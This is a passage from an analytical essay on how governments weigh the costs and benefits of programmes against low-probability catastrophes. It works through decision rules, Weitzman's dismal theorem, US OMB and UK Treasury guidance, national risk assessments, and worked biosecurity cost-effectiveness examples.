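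In this example, three models of the hypothetical country differ only in the baseline. Each figure is the expected loss over a decade plus the cost of the policy, in billions of dollars.

| Policy | Baseline 0.01% | Baseline 0.1% | Baseline 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| $5 billion, cuts the risk by 10% | 23 | 185 | 1,805 |
| $50 billion, cuts the risk by 30% | 64 | 190 | 1,450 |

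The small programme is the robust choice if "acceptable" means never doing much worse than having no programme. In one model it leaves the country $3 billion poorer than no programme would, and in the other two it does better than no programme. But if the high baseline is right, the small programme is $355 billion worse than the large one. Some analysts therefore prefer to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between a policy and the best one in the same model. They would choose the large programme, whose largest regret is $44 billion.

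The definition of "acceptable" thus determines the result, and the choice of models can too. Adding ten more models with low baselines would make the small programme fail in most of the models, even though nobody would have learned anything new about the risk.

The method can still narrow a dispute. If the two lower baselines are equally likely, the large programme has the better average result whenever the high baseline has more than about a 6% chance of being right. People who disagree on the exact probability might still agree on whether it is above 6%. They might also agree to begin with the small programme and expand it if signs of a high risk appear, as long as those signs would come before the catastrophe.

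### Planning for the worst case

Under maximin, a government chooses the policy whose worst result is the least bad. In the table, that is the large programme, because its $1,450 billion is the smallest figure in the last column. Catastrophic precaution is a looser version, in which the government guards against the worst credible catastrophe without waiting for agreement on its probability.

The case for precaution is that officials have often dismissed disasters that later happened. Farber lists hijacked airliners used as weapons, blowouts on deep-water oil rigs and a tsunami that caused nuclear meltdowns. Requiring officials to consider the worst case might correct this habit.

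Maximin ignores probabilities even when analysts know something about them. The large programme would still rank first in the table if good evidence showed that the high baseline had only a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Mueller and Stewart give the example of Vice President Dick Cheney, who in 2001 wanted to treat a 1% chance that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon as a certainty. Doing so in a benefit-cost analysis would overstate the benefit a hundredfold.

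Worst-case reasoning can also support opposite policies. Mueller and Stewart cite the security analyst Bruce Schneier, who notes that a nuclear power plant could melt down, but a country without one could run out of power and fall into anarchy. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses poses the same problem, since the worst case is a pandemic with or without it.

Maximin gives an even stranger result if a government applies it to actual outcomes rather than to each model's average. Most programmes make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. The worst outcome with the $50 billion programme is that the country spends the money and the catastrophe happens anyway, which is worse than the catastrophe alone. Strict maximin would therefore reject any programme that left some risk of the catastrophe, however small.

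One compromise, called α-maxmin, is to take a weighted average of the results under the best and worst models. In the table, the large programme ranks first if the weight on the worst model is above about 10%. But the weight acts as a probability in the calculation, so people who disagree about the probabilities will probably disagree about the weight too. Farber also describes rules that keep the chance of a specified disaster below a fixed limit. People may find it easier to agree on such a limit than on a money value for the disaster, but officials still need to estimate the chance to know whether a policy meets the limit.

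### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that for some catastrophes, the standard calculation of expected benefits has no finite answer. This result, the dismal theorem, depends on three assumptions:

- An extra dollar becomes more valuable as people become poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero.
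- Nothing that analysts know rules out losses close to everything.
- The probability of extreme losses has a fat tail, meaning that it falls more slowly than exponentially.

Weitzman makes the last assumption because nobody can learn the chance of extreme events from limited experience. Even if losses follow a bell curve, analysts have to estimate its width from data. Averaging over all the widths that fit the data gives a curve with a much fatter tail.

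A simplified version shows how the total becomes infinite. In a common economic model, halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. Suppose the chance that a catastrophe halves consumption n times is proportional to 1/n^4. Going from ten halvings to eleven then reduces the probability by about a third but quadruples the value of a dollar. The eleventh halving adds about 2.7 times as much to the expected value of a dollar as the tenth, and later halvings add even more, so the sum is infinite. Under these assumptions, society should be willing to give up almost anything now to guarantee slightly more consumption in the future. If the probabilities followed a bell curve instead, they would eventually fall more than fourfold with each halving, and the sum would be finite.

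For epidemics with a very heavy tail, capping the death toll at the world's population is enough to make the average loss finite. Weitzman's result is harder to avoid because, although consumption can't fall below zero, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

To show that this might matter in practice, Weitzman combined 22 climate studies with a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils. He estimated a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

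According to Bailey's *How Much Should We Pay to Avoid the Tiny Risk of Total*, the climate economist William Nordhaus replied that on Weitzman's assumptions, the world should pay $10 trillion to avoid a 1 in 100 billion chance of an asteroid impact. People don't spend money this way, though they might be neglecting small risks. Still, $10 trillion is very hard to defend, because even if the asteroid would kill all 8 billion people, removing that risk would be worth only $800,000 at a VSL of $10 million. Nordhaus also noted, according to Bet On It's *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology*, that climate change is not the only unlikely catastrophe to worry about. If several each justified unlimited spending, the theorem could not help anyone divide a budget among them.

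The economist Robert Pindyck replied in a 2011 journal symposium to which Weitzman (2011) also contributed, arguing that it makes little sense for the value of a dollar to rise without limit. With any cap on that value, the expected benefit is finite even if the tail is fat. In the simplified version, a cap at 1,000 times today's value would take effect after about five halvings, when consumption had fallen by 97%. Each later halving would add less to the expected benefit than the one before. Pindyck also showed that with a cap, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

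Weitzman had already accepted that the model needs some limit. He set it with a parameter like the VSL, but for the end of civilisation, and acknowledged that the results depend critically on this parameter, which nobody has measured. The theorem is therefore better read as a warning that an arbitrary cap can determine the result than as a case for unlimited spending. An infinite expected loss would also be useless for choosing between programmes, because two programmes that each left part of the tail would both leave an infinite loss.

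The core formula in the first section avoids the infinity by valuing a fixed number of people at a fixed VSL, but its users must still choose a cap on the death toll.

### More than one catastrophe

A government that faces several catastrophes can go wrong by assessing them separately, even if it knows every probability. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show this in *Averting Catastrophes* with two catastrophes that are certain to happen later unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later, and society would pay up to 40% to prevent just one. Each programme therefore passes a benefit-cost test on its own. The table measures welfare as minus the sum of 1/consumption in the two periods, so numbers closer to zero are better.

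| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society does best by preventing only one catastrophe. After paying for the first programme, people are poorer, so giving up another 35% hurts them more. They would pay at most 33% of what they have left to prevent the second catastrophe, which is less than the second programme costs.

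An analysis that ignores other catastrophes can also undervalue each programme on its own. Society would pay 33% to prevent the first catastrophe if it were the only one, but 40% when there is a second, because people who might be poor later have more reason to protect what they will have. Adding up separate analyses still overvalues the whole set of programmes.

For the general case, Martin and Pindyck convert each programme's cost and benefit into changes in welfare, K and B. If society is already going to prevent catastrophe 1, preventing catastrophe 2 is worthwhile only if

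**B₂ / K₂ > 1 + B₁**

Many small programmes can have the same effect as a few large ones. If each programme costs 1.5% of consumption and yields a benefit worth 2%, society should carry out only 17, however many more are available. With stronger risk aversion, the number falls to nine or six. In another example, with three catastrophes, the best policy is to prevent the two with the lower benefit-cost ratios and accept the one with the highest.

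These results matter much less for programmes of the size that governments usually consider. If a country already has nine programmes that are each worth 0.2% of consumption, the tenth needs a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.02 instead of 1. That correction is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the probabilities. It would matter if a government considered spending a tenth or more of national income on preventing catastrophes.

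### When to pay for a better estimate

Sometimes the best choice is to find out more before deciding. The value of information is how much a study would improve the decision, on average. Krupnick, Morgenstern and colleagues (2006), in *Not a Sure Thing*, note that the National Research Council and OMB have called for analysts to estimate this value.

Suppose the $50 billion programme has a 30% chance of removing 0.1pp of risk, for a net gain of $150 billion, and a 70% chance of removing only 0.005pp, for a net loss of $40 billion. Its average net gain is $17 billion, so without more information the government should go ahead. The next table shows how a study would change this average, before subtracting the study's cost. It assumes that each year of delay eliminates a tenth of the programme's benefits but does not reduce its costs.

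| Information | Average net gain |
|---|---|
| None | $17.0 billion |
| Perfect, at once | $45.0 billion |
| Right 80% of the time, at once | $30.4 billion |
| Right 80% of the time, after two years | $20.5 billion |
| Right 80% of the time, after three years | $15.6 billion |
| Right 60% of the time, at once | $17.0 billion |

Perfect information is worth $28 billion, because it would avoid a 70% chance of losing $40 billion. A study that is right 80% of the time is worth $13.4 billion if the results come at once and $3.5 billion if they take two years. If they take three, the government should act now rather than wait. The study that is right 60% of the time provides evidence but is worth nothing, because the programme would still have a positive expected gain after a bad result, so the government would go ahead either way.

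The value of a trial's results depends on the decision they inform. The results of the 2025 laboratory trial of AI and novices would save $50 million a year for a government considering the $250 million safeguard described earlier, but nothing for one considering the $50 million safeguard. These figures assume the results are already known, whereas anyone deciding whether to fund a trial has to average the savings over the results it might have.

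Waiting is more attractive if the decision is hard to reverse, as Sunstein argues about regulation in general. A government can cancel a research grant after a year, but it can't recover the cost of a factory that nobody needs. Delay can also be irreversible if the catastrophe happens in the meantime.

The value of a study depends on the contested probabilities, but people who disagree about them may still agree that the study is worth funding. Suppose two analysts differ only on the chance that the programme is highly effective. One puts it at 20% and would reject the programme, while the other puts it at 40% and would adopt it. An immediate study that is right 80% of the time is worth $17.6 billion by the first analyst's figures and $7.2 billion by the second's, so both should support the study at any price up to $7.2 billion.

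## What government guidance tells analysts to do

Analysts who work for governments can't choose freely among these methods, because finance ministries and budget offices issue instructions on how to compare benefits and costs. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues Circular A-4 for regulation, such as a rule requiring every company to screen its DNA orders, and Circular A-94 for spending, such as a programme to build vaccine factories. In the United Kingdom, the Treasury's Green Book covers both regulation and spending.

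For catastrophes, the most important questions are whether analysts may use experts' probabilities, what they should do if nobody can agree on a probability, and how they should treat unquantified effects.

| | Probabilities from experts | Deep uncertainty | Unquantified effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-4, 2003 edition (in force) | Allowed, for example from Delphi studies | Scenarios without probabilities | Describe them, and do a threshold analysis if they are important |
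| A-4, 2023 edition (rescinded) | Allowed, for example from surveys of experts | Scenarios, with any evidence on which is likeliest | Rank them in a prominent table; break-even analysis optional |
| A-94, 1992 edition (in force) | Not discussed; objective probabilities preferred | Sensitivity analysis | List them, and measure them in physical units if possible |
| Green Book, 2022 edition | Left mostly to other guidance | Scenarios and switching values | Describe them, and show what it would cost to include them |

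None of these documents forbids an agency to use an expert's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

### Circular A-4 as it stands

The 2003 edition of Circular A-4 gives agencies three ways to deal with uncertainty, in increasing order of effort. They can describe the main uncertainties in words, recalculate the result with different inputs, or attach probabilities to the inputs and work out how likely each result is. OMB requires the third for rules with economic effects of $1 billion or more a year. The circular names Delphi studies as one source of probabilities and recommends expert judgement to fill important gaps in the data.

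Agencies usually combine such inputs by simulation, drawing a random value for each one thousands of times. OMB warns that simulation software often treats the inputs as independent. In the first section's example, where the inputs were correlated, treating them as independent gave a benefit-cost ratio of 2 for a programme whose true ratio was 0.72.

Economic effects include benefits, so a disputed catastrophe probability can determine whether a rule reaches the $1 billion threshold, and therefore whether the agency has to analyse probabilities at all. For example, the two safeguards in the biorisk survey could be worth $8.5 billion a year or $850 million, depending on how likely AI is to enable half of non-experts to make a virus. An agency that started from the lower figure and expected modest costs could skip the formal analysis that might have shown the higher figure was plausible.

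OMB asks agencies to focus on expected values and generally to assume that society is risk-neutral. Under that assumption, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. Worst-case estimates are usually inadequate on their own because analysts can't calculate an expected value from them, so maximin can't be the main result. The median of a skewed expert survey is also a poor choice as the only estimate, since an expected value requires the mean.

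If the science is too uncertain to estimate probabilities, agencies can present separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is. OMB doesn't explain how to choose a policy based on these scenarios. But it suggests treating delay as an explicit alternative when more research might help, provided the agency counts the costs of waiting.

### What the 2023 edition added

OMB told agencies in 2023 not to leave out an effect merely because estimates of it are highly uncertain. Leaving it out treats it as zero, which is often less accurate than an estimate based on the available evidence. In the previous section's dispute over a hypothetical programme, all the estimates were above zero, ranging from 0.001pp to 0.1pp.

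In the same passage, OMB asked agencies to be particularly careful with effects that are "highly speculative". It didn't say how these differ from highly uncertain effects. Supporters of a rule against AI takeover could have cited the phrase about highly uncertain effects, and opponents the one about highly speculative effects.

The 2003 edition of OMB's Circular A-4 presents break-even analysis as a way to handle unquantified benefits. In 2023, OMB suggested applying it to the probability of a catastrophe when an agency can estimate the damage but not how much its rule would reduce the probability. When two values are unknown, OMB recommended a table or curve showing the pairs of values at which benefits equal costs. It also warned agencies not to imply that they know whether the benefits would exceed the costs.

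OMB explicitly distinguished effects that are hard to quantify from effects that are uncertain, and agencies can go wrong by confusing the two. An effect is hard to quantify if the data are missing or if money is a poor measure of it, as with human dignity. It is uncertain if it might not happen. The deaths in an engineered pandemic are uncertain, but analysts know how to count and value them. An agency that lists them among its unquantified benefits has given up too early, since only the probability is missing.

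OMB asked for a prominent summary table of the effects that analysts could not quantify, with reasons for considering some more important than others. If analysts lacked the data or time to quantify an effect, OMB also suggested describing the research that would make it possible. That would be useful for catastrophes, where a trial could sometimes measure the missing input.

OMB also dropped the general assumption that society is neutral about risk. People insure their houses for more than the average loss, and a rule that helps most when things are otherwise going badly is worth more than its average benefit. For losses of income, one of OMB's suggested methods multiplies the average loss by a weight:

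**weight = ([p × a^(1−e) + (1 − p)]^(1/(1−e)) − 1) / (p × a − p)**

Here p is the probability of the loss, a is the share of income people keep if it happens, and e measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. OMB's default for e was 1.4. For a 0.5% chance of losing a tenth of income, the weight is 1.08, so ignoring risk aversion makes little difference. The weight rises to 1.6 for losing half of income and 4.1 for losing nine-tenths. Ignoring risk aversion therefore undervalues protection against economic collapse, though by far less than the hundredfold disagreement over some baselines.

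Agencies still had no rule for choosing under deep uncertainty. In 2022 Legal Planet published draft wording that would have pointed them to α-maxmin, robust decision making and safe minimum standards, which keep a danger below a set limit unless the cost is unacceptable. The draft would also have required agencies to follow any instruction in the law authorizing a regulation, such as a requirement for an adequate margin of safety. OMB's section on uncertainty, issued a year later, recommended none of the three methods and described worst-case analysis as "of limited use".

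Two other changes would have affected the results more. OMB lowered the default discount rate to 2%, at which a dollar of benefit ten years away is worth 82 cents today. It also allowed agencies to count benefits to foreigners in their main estimate in some circumstances, whereas under the 2003 edition agencies report those benefits separately. Whether the main estimate includes them changes the value of the safeguards in the biorisk survey by a factor of 25.

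### The return to the 2003 edition

The 2023 edition of Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), an executive order that directed OMB to revoke the 2023 edition and bring back the 2003 text. OMB did so on 12 February. The White House list of OMB memoranda through late June 2026 includes no later memorandum on Circular A-4.

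The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) attributes the opposition to three changes that generally made regulations look better: the lower discount rate, attention to who gains and loses, and counting climate benefits worldwide. None of these concerns estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The advice on that seems to have disappeared because it was in the same document.

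Agencies can still do most of what it recommended. Under the 2003 edition, an agency can carry out a break-even analysis on a probability or include a highly uncertain benefit, but it can no longer cite an explicit instruction to do so if someone objects.

Newer policies matter more for whether a rule is issued at all. The January order requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and limits the total cost of new rules. These limits don't depend on benefits, so an agency might be unable to issue a rule whose benefits far exceed its costs.

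In October 2025 OMB also made it easier to repeal rules. According to The Regulatory Review, it cut the time for reviewing a repeal from 90 days to 28, or 14 if the agency considers the old rule unlawful. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda* quotes an instruction to presume that deregulatory actions do not trigger certain consultations or "substantive analytic requirements". If agencies took those requirements to include benefit-cost analysis, they could repeal a safety rule without estimating how much the rule had reduced risk.

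A contributor to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the memo conflicts with OMB's own benefit-cost guidelines. The benefits of repealing a rule are roughly the costs it imposed, but people lose the protection it gave them. An agency repealing a rule against a catastrophe therefore needs the same two uncertain inputs as an agency writing one.

Some economists still want a new edition of Circular A-4. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, supports revision with some caveats.

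### Spending and Circular A-94

The guidance on spending has a similar history. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025), issued on 8 April, revoked the circular's 2023 edition and reinstated the 1992 edition.

OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) applies to decisions to start, renew or expand programmes with measurable benefits or costs over three or more years. Agencies must follow it in the analyses they send OMB to support budgets and legislation. It doesn't by itself require an analysis for every programme.

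The main test is whether benefits exceed costs when both are discounted at 7%. Agencies also have to show how the result changes at other rates. This is a stricter starting point than for regulation, where the 2003 edition of A-4 calls for results at both 3% and 7%. The hypothetical country's programme barely passed at 7% when its benefits came after ten years. If they came after eleven, it would fail at 7% but still pass easily at 3%.

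Analysts could easily use the wrong discount rate. OMB (2026) published new inflation-adjusted rates for A-94 in March 2026, ranging from 1.1% for three years to 2.0% for thirty. These rates are only for leasing decisions and cost-effectiveness analysis, which looks for the cheapest way to achieve a given result, and not for benefit-cost analysis of regulation or public investment. A dollar of benefit ten years away is worth about 85 cents today at the new rates, but 51 cents at the rate for benefit-cost analysis.

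Analysts can sometimes avoid estimating the baseline probability by using cost-effectiveness analysis. OMB considers it appropriate when the government has already decided to provide a benefit, or when the alternatives have the same effects but those effects cannot be given a dollar value, as is often true of weapons systems. If Congress required the country to be able to vaccinate everyone within six months, an agency could compare the costs of different ways to meet that target without estimating the chance of a pandemic, but the comparison would not show whether the target was sensible.

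In the uncertainty section of its 1992 circular, OMB asks for expected values and, ideally, full probability distributions. It prefers objective probability estimates whenever possible and suggests insurance payments as one source. That works for floods and fires, but no insurance market prices an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. OMB's preference does not rule out subjective estimates, and agencies must explain the basis for whatever probabilities they use.

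Two of the circular's general principles are harder to follow. It tells agencies to count only effects that would not have happened without the programme, and to plan to check afterwards whether the benefits occurred. For a catastrophe that may never happen, an agency can check only the intermediate steps, such as whether a reserve factory can make an uncontaminated batch.

### Agency advice on asking experts

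Neither circular explains how to run an elicitation, but some agencies have published their own advice. For example, a white paper by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2009) covers what the results represent, which methods are available and what experienced practitioners consider good practice.

For the EPA's 2006 air quality standard, twelve experts gave probability distributions for how much fine particles raise the death rate. The EPA calculated the benefits separately for each expert instead of reporting only an average. The experts' central estimates put the benefits between about $9 billion and about $75 billion a year, all above the cost of about $5 billion.

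Forecasts of catastrophes are rarely so convenient. The air pollution experts were also interpreting studies that had followed hundreds of thousands of people for years, so their estimates had a much better basis than any forecast of an AI takeover.

A draft white paper on uncertainty from HHS, the US health department, has one appendix on formal, structured elicitation and another on choosing the shape of a probability distribution for simulations. That choice matters a great deal when an input could be anywhere within a factor of 100.

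Suppose experts say that the hypothetical country's baseline risk is most likely 0.1% per decade, with a low of 0.01% and a high of 1%. The next table shows the averages that four standard methods give for these three numbers, and applies each average to the $50 billion programme, which cuts the risk by a tenth. For the lognormal distribution, 0.1% is the median and the low and high are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

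| Distribution | Average baseline | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| PERT (counts the most likely value four times) | 0.24% | 0.9 |
| Lognormal | 0.27% | 1.1 |
| Triangular | 0.37% | 1.5 |
| Uniform (ignores the most likely value) | 0.51% | 2.0 |

Whether the programme passes depends on a choice that few readers of the analysis would notice. An agency could reduce this dependence by asking the experts for more points on the distribution, particularly near the top, which contributes most to the average.

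The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires federal agencies to get OMB's approval before they put identical questions to ten or more members of the public. Approval can take months, so the requirement encourages small panels. It would also slow down an agency that wanted to run repeated surveys like those the Forecasting Research Institute runs with its panel on AI.

### The Green Book

British analysts have to do a break-even analysis by reporting switching values, which are the values at which an uncertain input would change the recommendation. The details here come from the 2022 edition of the Green Book. The Treasury announced in June 2025 that a shorter edition would follow in early 2026, along with a review of the discount rate, so anyone using these numbers should check them against the newest text.

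The Treasury also tells analysts to correct for optimism bias, which is planners' tendency to underestimate costs and delays. Its supplementary guidance suggests adding up to 24% to the capital cost of a standard building and up to 200% for equipment and development projects, unless the planners have better evidence. The larger adjustment seems reasonable for new technology, since the expected cost of NASA's asteroid telescope at least doubled. There is no standard adjustment for estimates of how much risk a programme removes, although optimism could distort those at least as much.

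The Green Book's discount rate is unusual because it openly includes an allowance for catastrophe. The standard rate of 3.5% has three parts:

**3.5% = 0.5% for impatience + 1% for catastrophic risk + 2% for economic growth**

The 1% is the yearly chance of an event that would eliminate the returns from public projects or change them radically and unpredictably. If that chance stays constant, the probability of at least one such event in a century is 63%. Shulman and Thornley's figure for a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people is 17%. The Stern Review of climate economics, which the Treasury published in 2006, used 0.1% a year for human extinction, or about 10% per century.

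These figures describe different events. A new technology that made a railway worthless could count towards the Treasury's 1% even if nobody died. Using the 1% as a baseline probability in the benefit formula would therefore be a mistake.

The allowance also assumes that no policy can change the risk. Suppose a programme reduced the risk from 1% a year to 0.9%, lowering the discount rate by 0.1 percentage points. If the discount rate is the same every year, a benefit of £1 billion a year for ever would then be worth £29.4 billion instead of £28.6 billion, and every other long-lived public project would gain in proportion. A standard appraisal leaves out this gain because it holds the discount rate fixed.

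British and American practice differ more in the value placed on preventing a death. British departments use about £2 million, roughly a fifth of the US health department's central figure. At that value, the hypothetical programme's benefit from averting 10,000 expected deaths would be about $27 billion, far below its cost. Because of this difference, two governments could agree on both uncertain inputs and still reach opposite conclusions about the programme.

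### National risk assessments

Benefit-cost guidance covers how to use a baseline probability but not where to find one. National risk assessments are the obvious official source. The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register.

Departments write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, and officials and outside experts judge its likelihood. For accidents and natural hazards, they use past data and models where these exist. For attacks, they consider the attackers' intentions and abilities and the target's vulnerability. The 2023 register put each scenario into one of five probability bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The probabilities cover five years for most risks and two years for attacks.

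The top and bottom bands have no useful outer limit. Risks of 0.1% and 0.0001% fall in the same band, although the first justifies a thousand times as much spending as the second. The scale for deaths has a similar problem, because its highest level starts at just over 1,000.

The register's pandemic scenario assumed up to 840,000 British deaths and a 5–25% chance over five years, or about 1–6% a year. That likelihood is hard to reconcile with the historical record. If the deaths occurred within a year, they would amount to about 12 per thousand people, twice the worldwide intensity of the 1918 influenza. Marani and colleagues put the chance of an epidemic as intense as the scenario's at only 0.25% a year. Officials may have had a good reason for a higher figure, such as the growing danger from laboratories, or they may have combined the likelihood of any serious pandemic with the death toll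 of a very bad one.

The 2023 register discussed AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that develops over a long period, and gave no likelihood for a catastrophe.

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats that could set back or end human civilisation. Congress asked for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences reported separately. RAND carried out the assessment, which was published in October 2024 and covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes and rapid climate change.

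RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. It could use physical records for asteroids and supervolcanoes. It described how AI might cause a catastrophe or make other threats worse, but did not give a probability that an analyst could put into the benefit formula. Omitting one was defensible given the evidence, but it left departments without an official baseline for the risk on which forecasters disagree most.

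### What agencies do in practice

The Department of Homeland Security rarely publishes a probability for the attacks its rules are meant to prevent. Instead, it routinely uses break-even analysis, as it did for its rule on ammonium nitrate sales. Its Transportation Security Administration often lists several kinds of attack, estimates the loss from each, and calculates how often a rule would have to prevent that kind of attack to cover the rule's cost.

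Reporting a threshold satisfies the guidance, but it leaves readers to judge how often attacks would happen, which is the hardest part. Intelligence officials may have a better idea, but they can't publish it without helping the attackers. Calculating a separate threshold for each kind of attack also makes a rule look harder to justify than it is, as in Mueller and Stewart's analysis of counter-terrorism spending.

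No government seems to have published a benefit-cost analysis for AI that includes a probability of catastrophe. OMB has allowed agencies to use elicited probabilities since 2003, so the guidance can't be the main reason.

In *Guidance Is Not Enough*, a response to OMB's 2023 draft, Robinson argues that better instructions are not sufficient. Experience with catastrophes supports this. An agency that wanted an official estimate would need money for a good elicitation and staff able to run it. It would also have to defend the result in court, where a company's expert could present an estimate a hundred times lower. Describing the risk in words is cheaper and easier to defend, even when it leaves a rule's largest benefit out of the total.

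## How the inputs drive conclusions about biological risk

Agencies have published little on biological catastrophes, so the best-known calculations come from academics. Two of them support much more spending, and both include enough detail for a reader to change one input at a time and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### One programme, three baselines

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimate what it costs to save a year of life by making human extinction from bioweapons less likely:

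**cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)**

C is the cost of a programme, N is the number of events expected in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is the relative risk reduction.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. The World Bank estimated that this would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the cost at $250 billion over a century. They kept the 20% figure for ordinary biological attacks but assumed the programme would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone trying to cause extinction would probably design the disease to defeat medical countermeasures.

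They obtained the baseline in three ways:

- **A survey.** Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median chance of 2% that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and 0.05% that a natural one would.
- **Laboratory accidents.** A study for the US government put the yearly chance that American research on dangerous viruses accidentally causes a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, multiplied it by four to include other countries, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction.
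- **A power law.** In past data on chemical and biological terrorism, the share of attacks that kill at least x people is roughly x^(−0.5). With one attack a year, and one in ten of those that kill over 5 billion leading to extinction, the risk is 1.4 in a million a year. A similar calculation for wars gives 0.5 in a million.

These estimates range from 2% per century down to 0.00016%, a factor of 12,500. Each calculation uses the same cost and 1% reduction in risk, so the cost per life-year also varies by a factor of 12,500, from 13 cents to $1,600. Even $1,600 looks cheap, because the calculation includes about 10^16 life-years of people not yet born. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such totals are too high, partly because they ignore the chance that something else ends humanity first.

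### The result for people alive now

Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated the calculation with a discount rate, for policymakers who care mainly about the near term. At 5%, saving a life-year costs $1,300 to $52,000 under the survey baseline, $190,000 to $500,000 under the power-law estimate, and $330,000 to $16 million under the estimate based on laboratory accidents. They treat $100,000 as a reasonable price in rich countries, so the programme is worth funding only under the survey baseline.

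They also say that the programme is worthwhile if the yearly risk of extinction is above 0.0001. Their own results at 5% imply a threshold of about 0.0000026, nearly 40 times lower. A missing per cent sign would explain most of the difference.

Discounting gives future generations less weight but still counts them. An estimate can instead include only people alive now. Suppose a government pays $2.5 billion for a 1% cut in one year's risk of an event that would kill all 8 billion of them.

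| Baseline | Chance of extinction per century | Expected deaths averted in the year | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05–2% | 400–16,000 | $160,000–$6.3 million |
| Power law | 0.005–0.014% | 40–110 | $22 million–$63 million |
| Laboratory accidents | 0.00016–0.008% | 1–64 | $39 million–$2 billion |

At a VSL of $10 million, the programme passes across the whole survey range but fails on the other two baselines. At the worldwide VSL of $1.3 million that Glennerster and colleagues use, it passes if the chance of extinction is above about 0.24% per century, as it is in most of the survey range. The bottom of that range is misleading because it is the participants' estimate for natural pandemics, not a low estimate of the risk from engineered ones.

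Counting only people alive now also weakens Millett and Snyder-Beattie's conclusion that preventing extinction is more cost-effective than preventing smaller attacks. On their figures, averting a death in an attack that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people costs $12.5 million to $125 million. That range is about the same as the power-law estimate for extinction and mostly below the laboratory-accident baseline.

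Counting only extinctions is too narrow for an analysis of this kind, since an attack that kills 5 billion people and leaves 3 billion survivors is nearly as bad for people alive now. If the power-law calculation for terrorism includes such attacks, the cost per death averted falls from $22 million to about $3.3 million, and the programme passes the benefit-cost test at the American VSL. The laboratory-accident calculation leaves out even more, because it ignores 9,999 of every 10,000 pandemics. The government study estimated that an escaped influenza virus would kill 4 million to 80 million people. At those tolls, the omitted pandemics would kill an average of 640 to 640,000 people a year, 5 to 100 times as many as the extinctions that the calculation includes.

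The comparison omits natural pandemics, although the World Bank's 20% estimate was for pandemics in general. Fan, Jamison and Summers estimate that pandemic influenza kills an average of 720,000 people a year. Preventing 20% of these deaths for $2.5 billion would cost about $17,000 per death. Preventing only 1% would cost $350,000 per death, which still easily passes a benefit-cost test at the worldwide VSL. The programme therefore looks worthwhile even without an estimate of extinction risk, the input that varied by a factor of 12,500.

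### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley evaluate a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Their argument has five steps:

1. The chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people is about 1.85% per decade.
2. The package costs less than $400 billion over a decade and lowers that chance by at least 0.1pp.
3. The catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of under 9 billion. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by about 0.055pp, which averts 181,500 expected deaths among 330 million people.
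4. At a VSL of $7 million, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit-cost ratio is 1.6. The 1.85% baseline in the first step does not enter the calculation, since the $646 billion would be the same with any baseline. It affects only how achievable a cut of 0.1 percentage points seems.

At a cost of $400 billion, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points. The next table shows this cut as a share of Shulman and Thornley's baseline risk and of a baseline one-tenth as large.

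| Assumptions | Benefit of a 0.1pp cut | Break-even cut | Share of a 1.85% baseline | Share of a 0.185% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million VSL, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 0.062pp | 3.3% | 33% |
| The same, counting only Americans alive now | $517 billion | 0.077pp | 4.2% | 42% |
| $11.8 million VSL, 3% discount rate | $1.6 trillion | 0.025pp | 1.3% | 13% |

Removing 3% of a risk sounds modest, but removing a third would be remarkable for any safety programme. The choices of VSL and discount rate together change the answer by a factor of 2.5, much less than the choice of the disputed baseline does.

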